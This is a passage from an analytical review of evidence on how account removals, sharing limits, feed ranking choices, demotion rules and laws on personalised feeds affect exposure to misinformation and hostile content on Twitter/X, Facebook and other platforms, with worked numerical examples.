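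The effect may also have been temporary or limited to some communities. Broniatowski and colleagues (2025) found that the community around Trump's account posted far fewer vaccine tweets after the removals. But from March 2021 to late 2022, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from a related community of right-wing influencers were 3.6 times what earlier trends predicted, and the odds that it came from right-wing commentators were 2.7 times the predicted level. The commentators' tweets also received 88% more retweets per follower than predicted, and the quality of the sites they linked to declined.

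Their share of tweets rose partly because removing one group raises every other group's share, but this cannot explain the extra retweets per follower. Vaccines also reached most Americans in 2021, which could have provoked more activity in these communities regardless of what Twitter did. Broniatowski and colleagues therefore describe the changes as associations, and their data cover only tweets about vaccines. Both studies can be right if removals reduced misinformation for some weeks before other accounts took over the audience.

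It is even less clear whether the removals reduced political hostility. Buntain and Snegovaya followed 1,778 Twitter users who had answered a survey before or just after the 2020 election, and judged their politics from the news sites they shared. Liberals and conservatives moved further apart immediately after the removals, then drifted back towards the centre over the following year. Comparable Reddit users did not show the same pattern. But 443 of the Twitter users had stopped posting or disappeared by April 2022, and conservatives were more likely to have done so, so Twitter may have lost some of the people whose views mattered most to this question. They may also have kept sharing the same material on platforms such as Telegram or Gab.

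### Combining several weak measures

Because platforms rarely test measures on everyone, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, used a model to estimate their effects at full scale. They fitted it to 10.5 million tweets about false or misleading stories from the 2020 US election, divided into 454 bursts of activity. For each five-minute interval t, the model predicts the number of posts, yₜ, from the story's "virality", v:

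expected yₜ = exp(α + βvₜ₋₁)

vₜ = vₜ₋₁ × δe^(−λt) + ln(Fₜ₋₁)

Here F is the total number of followers of the accounts that posted in an interval. Posts by popular accounts therefore lead to more posts, while δ and λ make the story fade as people tire of it. The parameters α and β set the ordinary level of discussion and how strongly virality increases it.

The researchers then changed the model to represent each measure:

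| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts about the stories |
|---|---|
| Removing every post on a story after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Removing every post on a story after 4 hours | 56% |
| Cutting virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45% |
| Reducing everyone's sharing by 20% | 40% |
| Reducing everyone's sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Banning verified accounts after three false stories | 13% |
| Modest combination of measures | 53% |

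A small reduction in sharing causes a larger reduction in total posts, because each prevented post would have led to others. A small trial misses this further reduction. Twitter's prompt reduced sharing by 20%, so under the model, a prompt with that direct effect could have cut posts about false stories by more than 20%.

The 10% cut in virality is a much larger change than the 10% reduction in sharing, because virality depends on the logarithm of the number of followers. If 100,000 followers have just seen a story and nothing carries over from before, cutting virality by 10% has the same effect as reducing those followers to about 31,600, while reducing sharing by 10% leaves 90,000. Comparing the two rows of the table is therefore a poor way to judge which measure works better for the same effort.

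Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that a modest combination of measures could work where single measures would not. The combination reduces sharing by 10%, bans repeat offenders with a verified account or more than 100,000 followers, and continues the ban on 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021. It also slows 5% of stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those after four.

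They are probably right that several measures do more than one, but there is little sign that the measures reinforce each other. The reported range for the 1,504 accounts is a reduction of 10% to 23%. Taking 16% for those accounts, 26% for the sharing reduction, 13% for the bans and about 2% for the slowed stories, the posts that remain are

0.84 × 0.74 × 0.87 × 0.98 ≈ 0.53

This is a reduction of 47%, not far below 53%, and the wider ban on popular accounts could account for the difference.

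Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model counts posts rather than views. They left out the network of who follows whom because Twitter's ranking hid which followers saw each post. Their estimates therefore include posts prompted by recommendation, but cannot separate out how much of the reduction came through follower ties.

### What happens to useful sharing

Most sharing limits act on true and false posts alike. In *Economists have a method for reducing fake news on social media* (2022), the economist McAdams warns that limiting sharing could suppress useful posts along with false ones. The lower news knowledge in the trial by Guess and colleagues suggests that this is a real drawback.

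News organisations lose part of their audience too. In *Sharing News Left and Right*, Ershov and Morales (2024) examined more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets around the time of Twitter's prompt. Sharing of this news fell significantly, and it fell more for left-wing outlets than for right-wing ones. A rule that treats every post identically can still have unequal political effects, perhaps because some audiences respond more to a prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that Facebook's feed changes during the same election reduced news sharing.

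Forwarding caps also hinder organisers. Someone inviting 30 neighbourhood groups to a protest, or telling them where to find clean water after a flood, will hit the cap just as quickly as someone spreading a rumour. A professional campaign can hire people or use software to get around it, while a volunteer may give up. The burden is greatest where people rely on WhatsApp for news and have few other ways to reach many people.

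Measures based on content can avoid some of this, but they also lead to mistakes. Broniatowski and colleagues found that when Facebook removed false claims about vaccines, it also removed some posts in favour of vaccination. A temporary limit on fast-moving posts may be a better compromise, since most useful news is still useful after a delay of a few hours. Emergency warnings would need an exemption because they can't wait that long.

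### Which results apply to recommended feeds

People should still respond to prompts much as they did before, since they still have to press a button to reshare a recommended post, but the effect on exposure may differ. Friends' posts, both original and reshared, made up only about a fifth of Facebook feed views in spring 2026, whereas reshares alone made up more than a quarter of posts in 2020. Removing reshares today would probably cut less harmful content directly, and less news, than in 2020. But if early reshares help a post get recommended, the total effect could still be large, as in the simple two-route model.

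Demoting posts by reshare depth would work poorly on feeds that recommend posts from strangers. When a platform recommends an original post to a stranger, that view has a depth of 0 because it didn't come through a reshare. A false video could therefore reach millions of people without triggering the demotion. WhatsApp's forwarding caps could slow the video's later spread between group chats, but they would not limit the recommended views.

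Removing an account works on any kind of feed because the feed can no longer show its posts. On a platform like TikTok, however, a newcomer may soon replace it, and removing someone who only reshares videos would achieve less than removing the person who makes them.

In 2020, Twitter also turned off recommendations that showed people a stranger's tweet because an account they followed had liked it or followed its author. The company saw no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation and soon reversed the decision, saying that users were missing new conversations. It did not publish the size of the estimated change, so a modest benefit remains possible. Because those recommendations relied on ties between users, the result may not apply to a feed that selects strangers' posts by predicted interest alone.

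## Do changes to ranking, or feeds of followed accounts only, reduce harmful exposure?

Without changing the reshare button, a platform can rank posts differently or show only followed accounts. Field trials on Facebook show that ranking a kind of content lower reduces how much of it people see. The results for chronological feeds are mixed. On Facebook in 2020, such a feed cut uncivil posts by almost half but raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

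Many comparisons of ranked and chronological feeds change both the order of posts and whose posts appear. In the studies of Twitter and X, the algorithmic feed was ranked and included strangers' posts, while the chronological feed held only posts from followed accounts. On Facebook in 2020, both feeds drew on friends, Pages and Groups, so only the order changed. Nobody appears to have published a large trial of a feed limited to followed accounts but still ranked by engagement.

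### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some consenting users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

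Iyer reports that on Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Iyer also gives the sizes of the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil content.

Posting frequency may explain part of the rise in untrustworthy content. In a chronological feed, an account that posts 40 times a day gets 20 times as many places as one that posts twice. A ranked feed can space out a frequent poster's content and demote posts that fact-checkers have rated false. A chronological feed does neither, which would help untrustworthy sources if they post often, as the supersharers on Twitter did.

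A chronological feed can raise the share of untrustworthy posts and still reduce the number people see, if they see fewer posts overall. Suppose someone sees 1,000 posts a week in a ranked feed, and 20 of them (2%) are from untrustworthy sources. If a chronological feed raises that share to 3.4% and the person now sees 700 posts, the number rises to about 24. If the person sees only 500 posts, it falls to 17. At a 3.4% share, the number falls only if the person sees more than 41% fewer posts.

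*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* summarises a randomised experiment by Bandy and Lazovich (2023) that used Twitter's own data. The experiment found that abusive tweets made up a smaller proportion of the ranked feed than of the chronological one, but people with the ranked feed saw more abusive tweets in total, presumably because they read more.

People who leave one feed may also go to another. According to Iyer, users with chronological feeds spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or about 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the study. A platform could therefore reduce harmful exposure in its own app while people saw similar material elsewhere.

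Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. As in the trial that removed reshares, participants' friends kept their usual feeds, so what those friends saw and passed on still depended on the ranking.

### How the emergency measures affected the comparison

Bagchi and colleagues (2024) object that Facebook's temporary election measures may have made the ranked feed look unusually good. Many of those measures demoted posts, which has little effect in a feed that ignores scores, so they mostly benefited the control group rather than the chronological group.

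Suppose untrustworthy sources normally supply 3% of a ranked feed and 3.4% of a chronological feed, and emergency demotions cut their share of the ranked feed to 2%. Switching users to the chronological feed would then raise these sources' share by 70% in a trial run during the emergency, but by only 13% in the same trial run in an ordinary month.

The objection weakens the claim that Facebook's everyday ranking protected people from untrustworthy sources. It does not show that a chronological feed would be a remedy, because in this invented example that feed is still slightly worse in an ordinary month. Chronological feeds also have a drawback in any year, because a platform that gives up ranking can no longer demote a doubtful post. Its main options are then to leave the post up, label it or remove it.

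### Follow networks and ranking on Twitter in 2022

The study of partisan skew on Twitter used the 20 automated accounts from the earlier test of the "Who to Follow" box. Twitter's restrictions left 18 with complete data. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022, each account recorded the first 50 tweets in its chronological feed and the first 50 in its algorithmic feed. The accounts recorded 90,544 tweets in total.

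The researchers scored the political leaning of each tweet's author from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The average score was 1.54 points further right with a right-leaning follow network than with a left-leaning one. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed the average by 0.12 points, so the accounts followed had about 13 times as much effect as the choice of feed.

Ranking had a larger effect on false stories about the election, but the effect depended on how the researchers measured quality:

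| Politics of followed accounts | Sessions with an election rumour: chronological → algorithmic | Tweets linking to a low-quality site: chronological → algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning (5 accounts) | 2.5% → 0.4% | 0.7% → 0.1% |
| Neutral (8 accounts) | 2.6% → 6.0% | 2.5% → 1.3% |
| Right-leaning (5 accounts) | 14.2% → 28.3% | 5.8% → 0.7% |

For the right-leaning accounts, the algorithmic feed doubled the number of sessions with a rumour, from 34 to 68 out of 240. The changes for the other two groups were not statistically significant. The feed also cut the right-leaning accounts' low-quality links by almost nine-tenths, mostly because it showed fewer outside links overall. Most rumours evidently spread without a link, so the rumour count seems a better measure here than the link count, by which the algorithm would appear to have protected these accounts. However, the rumour count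 includes any tweet about a rumour, so it may include some corrections.

These accounts followed people but never liked, replied or reposted, so the results are hard to apply to human users. As in the "Who to Follow" test, Twitter had little information about each account except whom it followed, so the study's design partly explains the large effect of the follow network.

Suppose two people follow the same accounts and both see a rumour about stolen ballots. One scrolls past, while the other replies angrily and then gets more tweets on the subject. A passive account can at best approximate the first person's experience. Researchers cannot use it to measure how far engagement would have shifted the second person's feed towards rumours, or whether the follow network would still have had a larger effect.

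The researchers reply that many users are passive, since the median user among the least active three-quarters of Twitter users posts nothing in a month. But people who never post still click on posts, like them and spend time on them, and ranking models learn from those actions too.

### Follows that outlast the algorithmic feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recruiting human users. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the For You feed or the chronological Following feed, assigned at random. Before the study, 76% had used the For You feed, the default. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off separately.

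| Result after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Moved from chronological to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Moved from algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

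Turning the algorithm on changed some political views and whom people followed, but turning it off changed neither. The new follows would also have affected a feed without recommendations. The chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never moved.

This is good evidence that a follow-only feed can preserve some of a recommender's earlier influence. It may also help explain why the Facebook trial found no change in attitudes, since that trial only turned the algorithm off. To get the full effect of a follow-only feed, a platform would probably have to offer it to new users from the start, or prompt existing users to review whom they follow.

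However, the evidence on follows comes from only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, because the researchers could not collect the others' follow lists. The increase in following conservative accounts is likely between 0.5 and 7 percentage points. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from people who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the contrast, but it could not rule out differences in personality.

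The experiment did not measure false or abusive posts, and being conservative does not make a post harmful. Its closest measure of quality was the source of each post. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while political activists supplied 21.5% and 27.3% respectively. A feed of followed accounts only would therefore have shown these users more professional news, in contrast to Facebook, where content from untrustworthy sources rose.

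### Ranking by what people say they want

An engagement score counts a reply as a sign of interest even if the reader wishes they had never seen the post. A platform could instead ask people what they want to see and rank posts by their answers.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the top ten tweets from each feed and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users preferred the ranked tweets very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). But they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets to the ranked feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

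The researchers then ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. This hypothetical feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and people saw fewer tweets from political opponents.

People apparently don't mind hostility as long as it is aimed at someone else, so ranking by stated preference alone is a poor remedy for hostile content. A variant that ranked the less hostile first when tweets were equally wanted worked better. It greatly reduced hostile content without making feeds more one-sided. Both results come from re-sorting about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones that people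 would welcome from opponents. The study also did not measure whether tweets were false, and a reader who believes a rumour may well ask for more like it.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used the same data to see which accounts gained from ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. The participants' ranked feeds showed tweets from about 11,800 accounts, compared with 22,900 in their chronological feeds. Elon Musk's tweets appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 participants and the chronological feeds of 94. Accounts that posted agitating material also tended to gain from ranking. When a feed concentrates exposure in this way, penalizing a few prominent accounts should prevent more views than it would in a chronological feed.

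Engagement ranking can also favour unwelcome posts from accounts that people chose to follow. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security. They also classified the values expressed in posts from followed accounts. People's own values had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in those posts, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values that ranking made more prominent.

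Both correlations are weak, but the difference between them matters for feeds limited to followed accounts. All of these posts came from followed accounts, so removing strangers' posts from the feed would not have corrected the order. A platform that showed only posts from followed accounts but still ranked them by engagement would probably keep much of the problem.

### Demoting hostile posts and one-sided sources

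A more direct method is to identify an unwanted kind of post and rank it lower. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested this on X with a browser extension, without the company's cooperation. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the algorithmic feed. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party.

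In the study of stated preferences, demoting the hostile posts did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. That matters because platforms earn money from attention and may refuse a measure that drives people away. But the extension changed only what its users saw. If X itself demoted hostile posts for everyone, the people who post them would have a reason to write fewer or to disguise the hostility.

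*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a trial with 23,377 users that demoted politically like-minded sources instead of individual posts, cutting exposure to those sources by about a third. Users also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from repeat sharers of misinformation. Eight measures of political attitudes did not change, much as in the trial on untrustworthy sources.

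These changes did reduce exposure. The X and Facebook studies may have found different effects on attitudes because they demoted different posts, and friends who share a user's politics mostly post about other things. But the platforms, years and methods also differed, so the studies don't establish the reason.

Demoting hostile posts also depends on how well software recognises them. Suppose 5% of posts are hostile, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of other posts. Of every 10,000 posts, it would correctly demote 400 and wrongly demote 475. Demotion is less severe than removal, so a platform might accept that error rate if flagged posts drop slightly in rank, but not if they drop a lot.

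### A simulated change to X's formula

A platform might reduce exposure to low-credibility sources without classifying posts, by changing how it combines its predictions of users' responses. X adds these predictions up, so a tweet with few predicted replies can still score well if the model predicts enough likes and reposts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this helps low-credibility sources, which draw more of their engagement from quick reactions such as reposts. Among election tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up an average of 33% of replies, reposts and quotes when the tweet linked to a low-credibility site, and 46% when it linked to mainstream news.

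Their remedy multiplies the usual score by a "gate" between 0 and 1:

new score = usual score × 1 / (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/c))

R is the part of the usual score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, and c controls how sharply the gate closes. Suppose two tweets both have a usual score of 3.0, with θ at 1.5 and c at 0.5. A tweet with an R of 2.5 keeps 88% of its score and ends with a score of 2.6. A tweet with an R of 1.0 keeps 27% and ends with 0.8.

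Li and Gao tested the gate in a simulation based on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. They rebuilt a small version of X's 2023 ranking model and compared 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites with 2,500 linking to mainstream news. With θ at 2, the low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by 8.1%. The published changes imply that the share fell from about 44% to about 40.5%.

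Adjusting the weights worked less well than the gate. Of 2,083 sets of weights, 74% favoured low-credibility tweets more than the original weights did, and only 1% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. However, some sets achieved 64% of the gate's effect while keeping a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with X's original order, which a platform might find acceptable. Li and Gao's conclusion that reweighting is not a usable alternative is therefore too strong.

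The simulation probably overstates the gate's effect in a real feed. It gives each tweet exposure in proportion to its score, whereas a real feed shows only the highest-scoring candidates. The gate left the top 10% of tweets unchanged and mostly reordered the middle, which many readers would never reach.

The reason for the effect is also less clear than the theory suggests. Low-credibility tweets had no overall advantage to remove, since on X they averaged only about a third as many views as mainstream ones. Li and Gao also tested a dummy gate that used predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. Its effect was 12.1 units of exposure smaller than the real gate's, which was 37.8 in the main test. On those figures, a gate based on the supposedly wrong signals would achieve about two-thirds of the benefit, perhaps because mainstream tweets draw more engagement of every kind.

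Replies are not always thoughtful either. Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well but their replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. That finding rests on only 961 acts of engagement, about 7% of them replies. If it holds up, a ranking rule that rewards predicted replies could promote provocative posts. Users could also adapt to such a rule by ending every post with a question.

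Most importantly, the gate did not target false claims. Li and Gao checked 851 tweets with notes from X's volunteers, who had rated nearly all of the tweets misleading. The gate would demote these slightly less than similar tweets without notes. Its benefit is therefore a modest shift towards mainstream sources, and a platform would still need another signal to find false posts.

### Eligibility for recommendation and review by speed

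A platform can also set a higher standard for what it recommends than for what it allows. A post that fails only the higher standard stays online and can appear in followers' feeds, but candidate retrieval or a later filter keeps it from being recommended to non-followers. Facebook's 2020 rule on posts rated false and the extra checks in X's code both work this way.

If harmful posts reach viewers by the same routes as other posts, a standard that blocked half of harmful recommendations would directly prevent about 18% of harmful views on Facebook as it was in spring 2026, and about 45% on TikTok as it was from 2020 to 2022.

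There is little evidence from live platforms. The review *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* reports some evidence that YouTube steered traffic away from extreme content and towards mainstream media after it changed its recommendations around 2019. But the study of stated preferences notes that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. A rule about recommendations would not close those routes.

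Eligibility rules also depend on a person or an automated system judging the post in time. Platforms with few reviewers can have them check any post whose views are rising unusually fast. Unlike a limit based on reshare depth, this works on recommended posts, because it counts all views, however people came to the post.

Attention is concentrated enough to make such a check practical. Among the 18,884 election tweets that Li and Gao used to test their simulation against X's records, the most-viewed tenth received 98% of views. Reviewing only that tenth would have covered nearly all views, although it could not have prevented those that came before each review.

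Those early views can be numerous. If a post triggers a review at T views, its views double every d hours and the review takes h hours, then by the time of the decision it has

T × 2^(h/d)

views. With a trigger at 10,000 views and a three-hour review, a post that doubles every hour reaches 80,000 views. One that doubles every 20 minutes reaches about 5 million. Pausing recommendations during the review would prevent much of this growth, at the cost of delaying ordinary breaking news.

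Platforms do not appear to have published a trial of review triggered by view counts. The nearest evidence is a model by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in which removing all posts about a false story worked far better after 30 minutes than after four hours. This result supports acting quickly, but the model assumes that reviewers always recognise the false story.

### Laws that favour followed accounts

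Legislators have mostly regulated personalisation instead of virality. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. The duty has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023.

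Either a chronological feed of followed accounts or a list of the most popular posts in a country can meet this requirement, though their effects could be very different. In the simulations of platform structure, ranking the whole platform by popularity gave a handful of posts nearly all the attention. An option also does little for people who never choose it, and three-quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants had been using X's default feed.

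New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict personalised feeds for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Both laws exempt posts from accounts the young person has chosen to follow. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules, which were still in draft in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. Under that law, platforms must check users' ages from January 2027, and until then the law covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. Further court challenges could change either timetable.

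The two state laws are meant to reduce compulsive use. In the Facebook and Instagram trial, people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms, which suggests that such feeds could help, at least among adults. The evidence that they would protect teenagers from harmful posts is much weaker. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) shows that recommendations and sharing by contacts can be compared directly. The experiment randomly gave 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat articles from one source or the other, but measured only how novel the articles were.

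These laws use the follow graph to protect users, whereas sharing limits are meant to curb harm that spreads through it. A follow-only feed can keep a 14-year-old from seeing a stranger's video that encourages a dangerous stunt. But if the teenager's classmates reshare the video, the same feed may show it several times, and only a limit on resharing or action against the video itself would help.
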